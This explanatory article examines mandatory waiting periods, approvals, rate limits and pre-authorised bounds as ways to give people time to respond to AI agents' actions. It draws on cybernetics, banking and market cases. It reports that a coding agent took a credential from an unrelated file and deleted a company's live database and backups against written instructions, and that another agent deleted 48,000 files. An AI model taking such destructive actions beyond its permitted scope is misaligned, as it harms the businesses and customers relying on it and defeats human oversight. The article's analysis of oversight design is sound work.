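# Mandatory delays that give people and institutions time to respond to AI actions

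## Why some AI actions are made to wait

A mandatory delay is a required minimum time between proposing an action and carrying it out. Consumer law gives buyers a cooling-off period, stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall, and some blockchains delay changes to their code for days. People now apply the same idea to AI agents, which are systems that act on their own through other software, for instance by sending payments or deleting files. An agent can complete such an action before anyone knows it has started, and a required wait is one way to give people and institutions time to respond.

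On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms, before anyone had time to respond. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It looked for another key, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data, to delete a storage volume. That volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system did not require confirmation. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental counters where nobody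 had a record of them.

The terms used to discuss delay fit this case closely. The *proposal* is the moment an AI system's intended action is fixed and open to inspection. Here, that was after the agent had composed its delete command but before Railway's servers ran it. *Execution* is the moment the action takes effect in the world. A *regulator* is whatever detects and corrects the effects of an action. The term comes from control theory and can refer to a person, an organisation, an ecosystem or a state; a government body is called an *agency* here. Crane was the regulator, supported by Railway's staff. *Response time* is the time a regulator needs to notice, understand, decide and act. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the repair took far longer. The *response window* is the time available before an action takes effect or becomes impossible to undo. At PocketOS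 it was at most nine seconds, and in practice zero, because nobody knew there was a proposal to object to.

Railway already had a delay for this action. A person who deleted a volume in the company's dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, explains that there was no such delay when a program sent the same instruction through the API, the channel by which software gives Railway orders. A week after the deletion, Railway extended the 48 hours to volume deletions over the API. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) gave this reason: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Human slowness had provided a short wait without anyone needing to make it a rule.

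The new rule had gaps. Abdelwahab wrote that all deletes now had the 48-hour window, but the changelog covers only volumes. In a later support thread, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, Subham asked for a whole project to be restored, and Railway replied that deletions by command line or API were still immediate and permanent.

PocketOS got its data back, as Railway confirmed in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups off site. The deletion was therefore reversible, but more than 30 hours later nobody at Railway had been able to tell Crane that, and the rental firms still had to get through Saturday.

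### How far apart the speeds are

The gap between nine seconds and ten minutes is small compared with others in this subject. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (Orban, 2026), a theoretical paper on institutions and AI, puts machines at a thousand or more decisions a second, while a person needs 0.2 to 2.0 seconds for one assessment. Legislatures are much slower, and Congress can take several years to pass one law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares legislatures to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He notes that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI companies.

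| Who or what acts | Rough time | In seconds | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, one decision | a millisecond | 0.001 | Orban's model |
| Person, one simple judgement | about a second | 1 | Orban's model |
| Person, noticing a failure and raising the alarm | minutes | 600 | Crane at PocketOS |
| Organisation, changing a rule | days | 600,000 | Railway's new deletion rule |
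| Legislature, passing a law | years | 100,000,000 | Amodei on Congress |

These figures are orders of magnitude taken from single cases and one theorist's assumptions. Engineers have measured the human figures far more carefully for drivers and plant operators. The top and bottom rows still differ by a factor of a hundred billion, and an error in any one row would not change that much. Whether a wait is long or short therefore depends on the regulator. Forty-eight hours would have been ample for Crane but too short for Congress to act.

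One can close such a gap by speeding up the response or by slowing the action, as a waiting period does. Much of the writing on it favours a faster response. Amodei grants that governments are often slow for good reason, since they hold grave powers, but worries that their early moves on AI are at least a year behind. He calls for mandatory outside tests and a government power to block unsafe models. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, observe that courts answer questions about an agent's conduct slowly and after the fact, and propose that software check each act against the applicable law as it happens.

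### Wiener: too fast and irrevocable to interrupt

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had described the general problem more than sixty years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that even if people can eventually understand any machine's behaviour, their criticism will be too late to matter if understanding takes longer than the machine needs to finish the job. His example was a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall. He was arguing against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, so that they can always step in and correct it.

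An off switch does not solve this problem. Wiener wrote that human action depends on feedback, so a person who lacks information cannot use even a control that works perfectly. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because they receive no signals about the position of their limbs. Similarly, someone in charge of a machine that handles data faster than they can follow can turn it off but does not know when to. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Even a factory that is not fast by machine standards can ruin its owner if he learns too late that he should stop it.

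Wiener concluded from this that if we use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the information to step in before it finishes, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. He took the speed and irrevocability as given and asked for certainty about the purpose. A mandatory wait gives people time to step in, so they don't have to be sure of the purpose in advance. That advantage is relevant to PocketOS, where the agent deleted the volume despite written instructions against destructive commands.

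Wiener had little evidence. He relied on checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, on reasoning, and on fables such as the sorcerer's apprentice. He also treated "fast" and "irrevocable" as one problem, but the PocketOS case shows that they are separate. The action happened too fast for Crane to intervene, but the surviving backups limited the loss. Wiener's general claim does not depend on his examples, though. He argued that trouble arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. He applied this to scientists, who work inside a process so slow that fifty years count as a day, and he rejected the assumption that the faster we put new powers to use, the better.

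### Beer: disturbed again before it has settled

Wiener considered an owner or driver facing one mistake by one machine, while the British cybernetician Stafford Beer asked what happens to an institution when disturbances keep coming. His Massey Lectures, broadcast by Canada's CBC in 1973 and published as *Designing Freedom*, treat a school system, a company or a government as a dynamic system in constant flux. Solving for Pattern's *Stafford Beer* (2013) reproduces the steps of the argument from the first lecture. The more states a system can take (Beer's word is "variety"), the greater the flux. The system is stable if it returns to equilibrium after a disturbance, and the time this takes is its *relaxation time*. Beer warned that an institution never settles when the next shock arrives before the relaxation time has passed, and that it fails if this goes on.

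A toy model, which is not Beer's, shows how much the time between shocks matters. Suppose each shock pushes an institution one unit away from rest, the displacement then fades exponentially with time constant *r*, and a new shock arrives every *t*. The displacement just after each shock tends towards 1/(1 − e^(−t/r)). With shocks three time constants apart, that is 1.05 units, barely more than a single shock would cause. At one time constant apart, it is 1.58. At a tenth of a time constant apart, it is 10.5, and the institution stays about ten times as far from rest as a single shock would push it.

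Holding every action for the same 48 hours delays the whole sequence by two days but doesn't change the spacing between actions. An agency that receives a hundred disturbances a day will have two quiet days and then receive a hundred a day again. To help the kind of institution Beer describes, a rule has to put time between one action and the next. Beer's own remedy is to redesign the institution so that it settles sooner, which he thought possible because the way people organise a system is one of the things that control its variety.

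### What a wait can buy

Wiener's and Beer's problems require different things from a delay, and advocates of delay often have other purposes in mind. Delays have at least four possible benefits, and a delay can provide one without providing any of the others.

The most obvious reason for a delay is to give a regulator the chance to *veto* a proposal, or cancel it before it is executed. To do this, the regulator has to learn of the proposal, have the power to stop it, and be able to respond before the wait ends. It also needs enough capacity for the number of proposals. Orban gives an invented example of an environmental agency that used to process 200 permit applications a year at about 40 analyst-hours each, or 8,000 hours of work. Consultants using AI now send it 2,000 applications of similar apparent quality, which would take 80,000 hours. No fixed wait helps, since each new application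 joins a longer queue than the last. Orban expects the analysts to stop approving anything, because approving a fraudulent application is riskier for them than delaying an honest one.

A delay can also give people *time to learn*. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Delay eases the dilemma only if something informative happens in the meantime, such as a test or a small trial, and only if the decision is still open at the end. People learn nothing about a command's effects just by holding it in a queue. Waiting to learn can also go wrong if the technology keeps advancing in the meantime, as Amodei's own account illustrates. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic judged that binding AI laws would probably aim at the wrong risks, so it supported disclosure rules first, to gather evidence for better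 laws. That wait was reasonable, but it delayed only the rules, and by June 2026 Amodei thought policy was badly late.

A delay can also give people time for *preparing defences*, even if nobody can stop the action. Amodei describes how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that frontier models (those at or near the highest capability yet reached) pose real risks to cybersecurity. If a developer holds such a model back for some weeks, the people who maintain vulnerable software can use the time to repair it. They need to know what is coming and have enough staff to do the work. The delay may achieve very little if it binds only one company, because a rival could release a similarly dangerous model in the meantime. Advance notice can also help attackers if they can learn from it where to look.

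The last benefit is *damping*, which means that a wait keeps a self-reinforcing process from accelerating out of control. One example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models, which then do the same. Several 2026 proposals would add a waiting period to that loop. Whether the wait works depends on where it falls. Delaying the start of each round slows the whole cycle, so regulators can keep up. But a delay in correcting the process makes matters worse, just as a shower with a long pipe is hard to adjust because the water temperature responds late.

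In Orban's formula, each decision affects *b* others and checks catch a share *v* of errors at each step, so one error produces *b*(1 − *v*) new ones on average. Errors die out if this number is below one and multiply if it is above one. In the full formula, knowing where information came from also lowers the number. Without that adjustment, checkers have to catch more than 90% of errors when *b* = 10, and more than 98% when *b* = 50, for errors to die out. More time per decision can raise *v*, but lowering *b* requires restricting what follows from each decision. Orban presents the formula as a working assumption and proposes a 12-week trial in government grant panels to test it.

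### Waiting periods, pauses, caps and approvals

A *waiting period*, strictly, is a fixed minimum time, set by rule, between the proposal of a particular action and its execution. It ends automatically. The *default on expiry* is whether the action proceeds or lapses if nobody has answered by then. Railway's 48 hours are a slightly loose example, since they run from the delete command until the data is permanently deleted, and the deletion proceeds by default.

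A pause stops a whole activity, usually until someone decides to restart it or some condition is met. It can apply even when no specific proposal is being considered. Some people who want a waiting period for new AI models oppose a pause in AI development.

A *rate limit* caps how many actions, or how much change, may occur in a given time. It helps when harm builds up over many actions, but not when a single action does all the damage. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a cap of one file a second, the deletion would have taken over 13 hours, and somebody might well have noticed while most of the files were intact. The cap would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single command. Crane complained that Railway's API had neither a rate limit nor a cooldown for destructive operations,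 but only the cooldown would have prevented his loss.

Under an approval requirement, an action waits until a person approves it. Railway also has this in the form of "staged changes", which Abdelwahab describes as collecting edits to a project and applying them only when the user presses deploy. If the user never responds, the action stays blocked, whereas under a waiting period that defaults to proceeding, it goes ahead. But an approval requirement sets no minimum time, so a tired user can take half a second to approve a change that needed an hour's thought. A rule can require both approval and a minimum wait.

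### If nobody uses the time

The main objection to mandatory delays is that they protect people only if someone uses the time to review the proposed action. If no one does, an action that would have done harm on Friday does the same harm on Sunday, and every harmless action is delayed too.

In May 2026, a Railway customer posting as gcerdas16 asked to have a client's shop database restored, including its products and order history (*Need to restore a deleted project with production data*). The user had deleted it by accident and knew only that it happened between 7 and 10 May. If the deletion went through the dashboard, the 48-hour window almost certainly applied, and it had probably expired before anyone noticed the data was gone. The case shows that a window many times longer than an alert person needs to respond can still close unused, though this was a human mistake and one forum post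 can't show how common such lapses are.

The PocketOS case supports mandatory delays less strongly than it first appears to. Crane reacted within ten minutes because the damage alerted him when his database vanished. A delay that holds back the whole action also removes that warning, so something else has to replace it, such as a message that the right person receives and reads. Agents that send many proposals a day will produce many such messages, most of them unimportant. Advocates of delay can fairly reply that a 48-hour wait at least makes a response possible, which nine seconds does not. It is still unclear how often people respond when they can, and finding out requires evidence from places that have used such delays for years.

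## Deciding which actions wait and which go at once

A wait helps only when someone uses it, so it makes sense to delay only those actions where someone would have something useful to do with the time. Holding every action is simpler. *LERA* (Liu, 2026) proposes an architecture that does this. Its normal state is "Default-Block", in which nothing executes until a separate judgment has cleared it. Liu compares this to a circuit breaker, which lets no current flow until someone closes it. In most automated systems, by contrast, an action runs unless something interrupts it, which is how one command could delete PocketOS's database.

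Holding every action is hard because an agent that pays bills and books deliveries may send hundreds of instructions an hour to other software. *AESP* (2026), a design for payments by AI agents, points out that having a human approve each one defeats the purpose of delegating. Under that design, software checks each payment against the owner's policy, then either permits it or passes it to a person. The same paper found no earlier work that measured the delay, false alarms and inconvenience such control causes, so people who decide which actions should wait are now relying mostly on reasoning.

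### Four questions

Four questions are enough to decide whether most actions should wait or go at once. They overlap with the criteria in Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) for deciding how much an AI system may do alone when it builds, defends or tests software.

*Can the action be undone, and how quickly?* Ghanem ranks reversibility above everything else because it "converts an error into a cost". How long the reversal takes matters as much as whether it is possible. PocketOS recovered its data, but only after the Saturday customers had arrived. Undoing an action in three days helps little if the harm occurs on the first, and an untested undo procedure may not work. Some actions can also be reversed only with an outsider's help. A sender can't recall an email, and a bank can return a payment only if the money is still in the account that received it.

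Whether an action should wait depends partly on how fast harm would spread if it were wrong. A mistaken price on one product loses a shop some money by lunchtime, while a faulty update sent to every till closes the whole chain. The same bond sale might deserve different treatment on different days. In his lecture slides on the financial system, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Danielsson notes that a shock that is manageable on a calm day can become systemic during a liquidity crisis, when cash is hard to raise.

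*What does each hour of delay cost, and whom?* Trading gives an idea of how high the cost can be. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined 15 trading agents built on language models and found that the most widely used framework takes more than four minutes to reach a decision. By then it may be acting on old prices. Its stop-losses, which are instructions to sell once a price has fallen to a set level, can come too late to contain the loss. Nobody imposed those four minutes; they come from slow models and from agents passing messages to each other. An imposed wait would do the same damage. In other fields an hour may cost nothing until a deadline passes and a great deal afterwards. And whoever orders a wait often doesn't bear its cost. A bank that holds a suspicious transfer protects itself against a fraud claim, and if the transfer was honest, it is the customer who loses the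 flat. (Weighing this cost against the harm, to arrive at a number of hours, takes a formula.)

*Would a regulator learn anything during the wait?* Learning justifies a wait only if somebody can use the time to find out a fact they did not have when the agent made its proposal, by making a phone call, running a test or asking a colleague. Otherwise, the wait needs another justification, such as preparation or damping.

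A second AI model can do some of the checking, but only if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the rate at which the checker misses the first model's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else planted. Suppose it misses 30% of the first model's flaws and 10% of the planted ones. The ratio is 3, so the review lets through three times as many of the first model's errors as the checker's results on planted flaws would suggest.

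### Three actions sorted

An AI agent at a company might propose three actions. The first is to block, for an hour, an internet address that is being used to try stolen passwords. The second is to pay a supplier £80,000 using bank details that changed yesterday. The third is to replace the software that detects intruders with a version retrained on last week's network traffic.

| | Block an address for an hour | Pay £80,000 to new bank details | Switch to a retrained detector |
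|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Automatic, within the hour | Unlikely once the money has moved on | Minutes to restore the old version; no undo for attacks it missed |
| Spread of harm | A few locked-out users | Immediate, but limited to one sum | Invisible until someone notices |
| Cost of waiting | More password guesses against customers | Little before the due date | Slightly worse detection |
| Learning | Hardly any | One call to a phone number already on file | None without a test |

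The block should take effect immediately. Ghanem reaches the same conclusion about a block that expires automatically, and adds a rate limit and spot checks afterwards. This conclusion depends largely on the expiry, because a permanent block on an address shared by a whole office could keep everyone there out until someone complained and got it lifted.

The payment should wait, and not for long, since a single call to the supplier settles the matter. An afternoon might do.

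The retrained detector should not go live at once, even though the company keeps the old version and can restore it in minutes. An attacker who knew about the retraining could have planted examples in last week's traffic to teach the new version to ignore a particular attack. For this reason, Ghanem reserves the decision to retrain for a senior person and requires a further approval before the change takes effect. A fixed wait of 24 hours would be nearly useless, because the planted examples would remain undetected. The company needs to run an independent test on data that was not used to train the detector, and the wait should last as long as the test takes.

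Sometimes the answers conflict, most seriously when an action is both urgent and hard to undo. Ghanem compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. If an attack allows two minutes and a review takes ten, asking for approval is pointless. The organisation can either give permission beforehand or decide that the machine will never take that action.

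### The pre-authorised envelope

Approving actions in advance requires more care than labelling them "autonomous". A *pre-authorised envelope* is a class of actions that people have approved in advance to be carried out immediately within set bounds. Ghanem describes how one works for security software, for example when it blocks addresses.

A named person who will answer for the results decides which actions can go at once. Ghanem wants this person to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models. They describe a class of action, such as "block one outside address", and set its bounds. For example, a block may last at most an hour, cover no more than 50 addresses at a time, and never include the payroll provider's. Every action within the bounds must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and someone should test the reversal before the bounds take effect.

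Once the bounds are set, software that the agent does not control checks each proposal against them. A proposal inside the bounds executes at machine speed. A supervisor watches the general pattern, can stop the whole class of actions at any moment, and later audits a sample. A proposal outside the bounds joins a queue for approval. If the action can't wait for approval, the agent must not take it.

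That last provision is the severe one. Suppose an attack comes from the payroll provider's address at three in the morning, when everyone who could approve a block is asleep. The agent may not block the address on its own, so the attack continues. The person who set the agent's bounds accepted that risk to ensure that no error could stop the wages. If they find the risk unacceptable, they can pay for someone to be awake or widen the bounds. Under Ghanem's scheme, only a person may change the bounds, and the organisation records who made each change.

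Ghanem argues that auditing a sample catches more errors than approving every action when volume is high, because people who approve a constant stream of mostly correct proposals stop checking them properly. If an agent makes 2,000 changes a day and a reviewer has four hours to check them, reviewing everything leaves about seven seconds for each change, while reviewing a random 5% leaves nearly two and a half minutes. If one change in a hundred is faulty, the sample will contain about one bad change a day, and the reviewer should notice a pattern within the week. About nineteen other faulty changes will get through each day, which the company can tolerate only because it can undo them.

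### What a rule written in advance leaves out

Blycha and colleagues, whose proposal to check each act against the law was discussed earlier, take the same approach from the legal side. The responsible person cannot judge each act as it happens, so they make their judgments when drafting the rules, and software applies them before every act. The lawyers compare this to an investor who sets buying and selling prices in advance. A trade within those settings is fairly considered the investor's own, even if they were asleep when it went through.

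Such rules can only constrain what their drafters thought to mention. Blycha and colleagues discuss a legal scholar's example of an agent that runs an online business profitably by dubious means. The rules might cap the value of each deal and list the firms the agent may deal with, but the agent could obey both and still post misleading prices. Adding more numerical limits doesn't entirely solve this, since a capable agent is likely to reach the goals people can measure at the expense of those they can't. The proposed remedy is a second check, in which software compares the proposed act with a standard in ordinary language, such as "do not mislead customers", and refers the act to a person if it meets the numerical rule but seems to break the standard. Because this check involves some judgment, it is more flexible than a numerical rule but also less reliable.

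Limits on single actions also fail to restrict the total. An agent allowed to spend up to £500 at a time can make 200 payments of £499 and spend £99,800 without breaking a rule. A cap on the daily total, or on the number of payments, prevents this. A harder problem, described in Danielsson's slides, is that the harm an action does depends on the state of the system. People who set limits when the system is calm will tend to choose ones that suit those conditions.

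Sending the doubtful cases to a person also doesn't remove the problem of volume. In Blycha and colleagues' scheme, the software responds to a large number of referrals by narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. This stops an agent from wearing its supervisor down, but it doesn't improve the attention the supervisor gives each case, which the lawyers concede is outside their design. They have not yet tested the scheme, but plan to simulate it.

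Liu's blocked-by-default system requires a judgment that no one can bypass, but leaves open what does the judging, and allows algorithms and fixed rules to contribute. If a rule approved last month can supply the judgment in a millisecond, the system will behave much like one with a pre-authorised envelope, but if a person has to look at each case afresh, it will be as slow as that person. So the dispute is mainly about whether an earlier judgment about a class of actions counts as a judgment about a particular action in that class. For actions that can be undone, the earlier judgment seems good enough. Liu has the better argument for a deletion or a large payment, where the details of the case matter and the action cannot be undone.

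### Bank runs: when the authorities are the slow party

The people most opposed to requiring human approval in fast systems point to bank runs and network intrusions, two cases that are hard to answer. In both, harm is already under way, and a delay would hold up the action meant to stop it.

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with many customers in the technology industry, announced on 8 March 2023 that it was selling securities and intended to raise capital. The next day its depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, according to *Key Takeaways* from the Federal Reserve's own inquiry. Managers expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March, but the state's banking agency closed the bank that day. Lang and Saphir (2023), in *Speed of US bank failures to play starring role*, report that the bank went from functioning lender to seizure in about 36 hours and that depositors withdrew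 $42 billion in 24 hours, which comes to $29 million a minute. The Federal Reserve opened an emergency programme of loans to banks on 12 March, according to *Bank Regulation*, a review by Congress's auditor, the GAO. That was quick by official standards, but the bank had closed two days earlier.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that AI will make such episodes much faster. When a shock arrives, each bank must decide whether to stay in the market or run, which means selling risky assets and pulling back its cash. The first to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. If AI systems make this decision, many of them may come from the same few suppliers and be trained on similar data. If they all predict that the shock will pass, they buy what others are selling and the trouble disappears. If they predict a crisis,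 each tries to get out first, and a crisis that used to take days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours. Markets would usually be calmer than before, but the occasional bad days would be far worse.

The argument's most original step is that an AI system deciding whether to join a run will consider what the central bank is likely to do. If help seems likely to come late, running becomes the sensible choice, so a slow authority makes a crisis more probable as well as more damaging. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), by the same two economists, develops the point with a game-theoretic model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose running always costs a bank 5% of its assets, while staying costs nothing if the panic fades and 60% if it doesn't. The bank will stay only if it puts the chance of a crisis below about 8%. If official loans arrive in time nine times out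 of ten, and cut the loss to 10% when they do, the average loss in a crisis falls to 15%. The bank will then stay as long as it puts the chance of a crisis below about 33%, so the expectation of loans can prevent some runs even if no bank borrows.

Danielsson and Uthemann therefore conclude that having a person approve emergency support may be counterproductive. They want central banks to lend automatically once market indicators cross set thresholds. To stop banks from taking bigger risks because a rescue is certain, borrowers would have to post collateral agreed beforehand, and the central bank would lend less than the collateral is worth. The central bank would authorise this lending in advance, in calm conditions, so that the money could be released at machine speed.

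The claim that AI will compress a crisis into minutes rests on a model and on argument, and the customers who ran on Silicon Valley Bank were human. The two economists also hold that AI is least reliable in a crisis, because every crisis differs from those in the data, which is a reason not to let an AI system decide how much to lend. Simple thresholds are safer in that respect, but they too are based on past crises. Banks can be reassured only by help they know about, but if everyone knows the threshold, somebody may try to push the market across it.

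The Federal Reserve's account also suggests that the worst delays came long before the run. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to downgrade the bank's rating, but the bank failed before they finished. The inquiry called the Fed's supervision "too deliberative" and too focused on gathering more evidence. Supervisors kept gathering it well after they knew enough to act, and any delay meant to let people learn more carries the same risk.

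One could instead delay the withdrawals. Holding every transfer above some size for two days would have kept Silicon Valley Bank running until the weekend. But companies needed that money for wages, and depositors who expect a hold have good reason to withdraw their money before it begins.

### An intruder on the network

If a server starts copying customer records to an unfamiliar address at one gigabyte a minute, an analyst might need 20 minutes to work out whether this is theft or a badly labelled backup. If it is theft and the server stays connected, 20 gigabytes will be gone by then, and nobody can get them back. Software could prevent that loss by disconnecting the server at once, at the risk of interrupting service for 20 minutes over a harmless backup. If theft and a backup were about equally likely, most companies would disconnect first. Ghanem lists disconnecting a leaking machine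 among the decisions that have to be made faster than anyone can consult a person, because delay can itself help the attacker.

Blycha and colleagues cite NVIDIA, the chip company, as stating that its Sentry design can quarantine an AI agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area.

There is good evidence that machines can also find and repair flaws without supervision. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the rules forbade human help. Ghanem reports that the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those, or about 37. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and repaired 11 of them. Holding every such repair for a few days would leave known holes open for longer, on top of the delays from maintainers' existing backlogs. But the systems produced no accepted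 repair for about a third of the planted flaws they found. Ghanem proposes letting machines install repairs on live systems only after fixed tests, on a few computers first, and with automatic reversal if something breaks. People would almost certainly learn something during a pause between the first few computers and the rest, which is true of few delays.

### Holding only the suspicious cases

Banks can delay suspicious payments to prevent fraud without driving customers away by holding every payment. In the UK, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, let a bank delay a customer's payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. The normal deadline for a payment is the end of the next business day. The bank must form its suspicion by then, and it may use the extra time, up to the end of the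 fourth business day, only to contact the customer or someone else, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and what would resolve it, and cover any interest or charges the delay causes.

Holding a suspicious bank payment does well on the four questions. A fraudster will usually have moved the money on within hours, so the payment is close to irreversible. The loss doesn't spread beyond the one account. The bank bears part of the cost of waiting, so it has a reason not to hold payments carelessly. The bank can learn what it needs by talking to the customer, whom the fraudster may have told to hurry and speak to nobody.

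A selective delay, however, depends on how accurately suspicious actions are identified. Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 200 of them fraudulent, and its software flags 60% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. The bank will hold 120 frauds and about 10,000 honest payments. Nearly 99% of all payments go through on time, but nearly 99% of those held are honest, and 80 frauds go through undetected. If the software flagged only one honest payment in a thousand, the bank would hold about 1,000 of them. Better detection therefore reduces the number of honest payments that a selective delay holds up, while a universal delay holds up all of them however good the detector is.

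The arrangement carries over fairly well to payments that AI agents make, if the bank contacts the owner rather than the agent. An agent that has fallen for a forged invoice would probably confirm the payment if asked.

### A delay for every market action

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, makes a much broader suggestion, for markets in which many firms' and consumers' agents deal with each other. For example, one electricity seller might cut its price slightly, and a large number of shopping agents might switch to it together. The seller, overwhelmed, raises its price, and the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which then has to do the same. No agent has done anything wrong, and none can see the whole pattern.

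The controls they propose include "mandatory transaction delays" between an agent's decision and the resulting action in the market. The delays are meant to give sellers, authorities and other agents more time to respond, and to damp the cycle. They cite *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by Hadfield and Koh, a survey of open questions for economists. The marketplace would impose the delay on everyone, which seems right because a firm that slowed only its own agents would lose business to firms that didn't.

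*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) divides an agent's trading into two stages. In the first, the agent turns prices and news into a decision. In the second, approval rules, limits and supervisory checks turn the decision into an action in the market. Two agents can therefore reach the same decision but place orders at very different speeds or in very different sizes. A marketplace can add a delay at the second stage without knowing anything about the AI model that made the decision.

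Whether a delay would calm the market depends on its design, and Reid and colleagues give neither a length nor a test. A uniform wait leaves the spacing between orders unchanged, as with the shocks to Beer's institutions. If 100,000 agents spot the price cut within the same second, their orders all arrive together a day later, based on day-old information. If each order instead waits for a random time of up to 24 hours, about 69 arrive each minute. The seller can then raise its price after the first thousand, and the remaining agents can reconsider if the rules let them withdraw their orders. That would damp the cycle, but it would be somewhat unfair to the household whose agent drew 23 hours.

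The effect of a fixed delay depends on whether sellers can see the waiting orders. If they can, they have a day to prepare, as Reid and colleagues intend, but other traders could also see the orders and act first.

The same report offers a more selective control, a circuit breaker that slows or pauses agents when monitoring shows that too many are moving together. Like the bank's hold on suspicious payments, it causes no delay on ordinary days. But it works only if monitoring detects the herding in time, whereas a delay on every order needs no detection. Delaying every order seems to do little harm for shopping agents, whose owners would hardly notice an extra hour, but it could be ruinous in share trading.

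### Quick to stop, slow to make permanent

In many of these cases, the software blocks an address or disconnects a server immediately, while people take their time over deleting, paying or installing. More generally, under an *asymmetric* rule, an agent may stop or protect things at once but has to wait before it starts something new or makes a change permanent. The reason for the difference is how much harm a mistake can do. Disconnecting a healthy server by mistake wastes 20 minutes, while wiping one destroys whatever was on it.

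An action can often be split into a protective step that happens at once and a further step that waits. Security software can disconnect a server immediately, and a person can decide later whether to wipe it. A bank can hold a transfer immediately and refuse it only after talking to the customer. Protective steps should also end automatically unless a person renews them, so that a temporary block doesn't become permanent without anyone deciding it should.

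The same asymmetry can apply to agents' powers. Blycha and colleagues would let a machine-learning component watch an agent and learn from its supervisor's past decisions. The component could immediately narrow what the agent may do, refer a case to the supervisor or require a further approval. It could never widen the agent's powers, because that would require a formal change approved by the people responsible. A faulty component might therefore fail to stop a harmful act, but it could not authorise one that the rules forbid.

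Stopping isn't always safe, although everything above assumes it is. Disconnecting a hospital server that holds tonight's drug charts may do more harm than the leak. Ghanem requires a person's approval before software isolates a live machine, unless automatic restoration exists and has been tested. That is reasonable, but data keeps leaking while the person decides. A smaller step, such as blocking only the unfamiliar address, may be the best anyone can do in the meantime.

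Contracts create a similar difficulty. Blycha and colleagues note that wrongly narrowing an agent's powers can put its owner in breach, so they would have both parties set limits beforehand on how far the software may narrow those powers. Where a full shutdown would cause large losses, they prefer to reduce the agent's powers gradually. An agent that orders stock for a chain of shops might lose the right to take on new suppliers but keep placing its regular milk orders.

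An attacker can exploit a quick stop as well. If a burst of odd traffic is enough to make a company disconnect its server, someone who wants the server offline only has to send that traffic. Ghanem's criteria include whether an adversary can shape the information an action depends on, and such influence should count against automatic stops just as it does against automatic starts.

Some actions protect one party and harm the rest. A stop-loss protects the investor who set it, and delaying it can be expensive, as the trading agents showed. But when thousands of stop-losses go off together, the sales push the price down further and set off more. Similarly, a depositor who withdraws everything from a shaky bank is protecting their savings, but a bank run is many depositors doing this at the same time. A rule that let every protective action through immediately would speed up both the sell-off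 and the bank run. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whose protection counts. In a market or a banking system, everyone's presumably does, which can mean delaying the actions that individuals most want to hurry.

Even when stopping is clearly right, the person able to do it may hesitate. Reid and colleagues consider a failure that spreads through infrastructure shared by many firms, where shutting down the infrastructure would interrupt all of them. They found it unclear what legal protection an operator would have for shutting it down. An operator who expects to be sued for a false alarm will take time to be very sure. Legislators could promise protection to anyone who halts the system in good faith under agreed conditions, but they would have to do so before the emergency.

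## How quickly people and living systems respond

Response time has four parts: noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. A regulator can be quick at one and very slow at another. An operator who delays a shutdown for fear of a lawsuit has already noticed and understood the failure, and is slow only to decide. At PocketOS, Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data.

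The best measurements come from research on cars, because a driver who has been reading may have to take the wheel from an automated system within seconds. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of smells and sounds as warnings, divides the driver's task into six steps. The driver notices the request, interprets it, turns back to the road, selects an action, intervenes and then steadies the car. A warning can get the driver's attention and still leave too little time to work out what is happening on the road. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, report that drivers take longer to move their arms to the controls than to perceive the warning and think about it.

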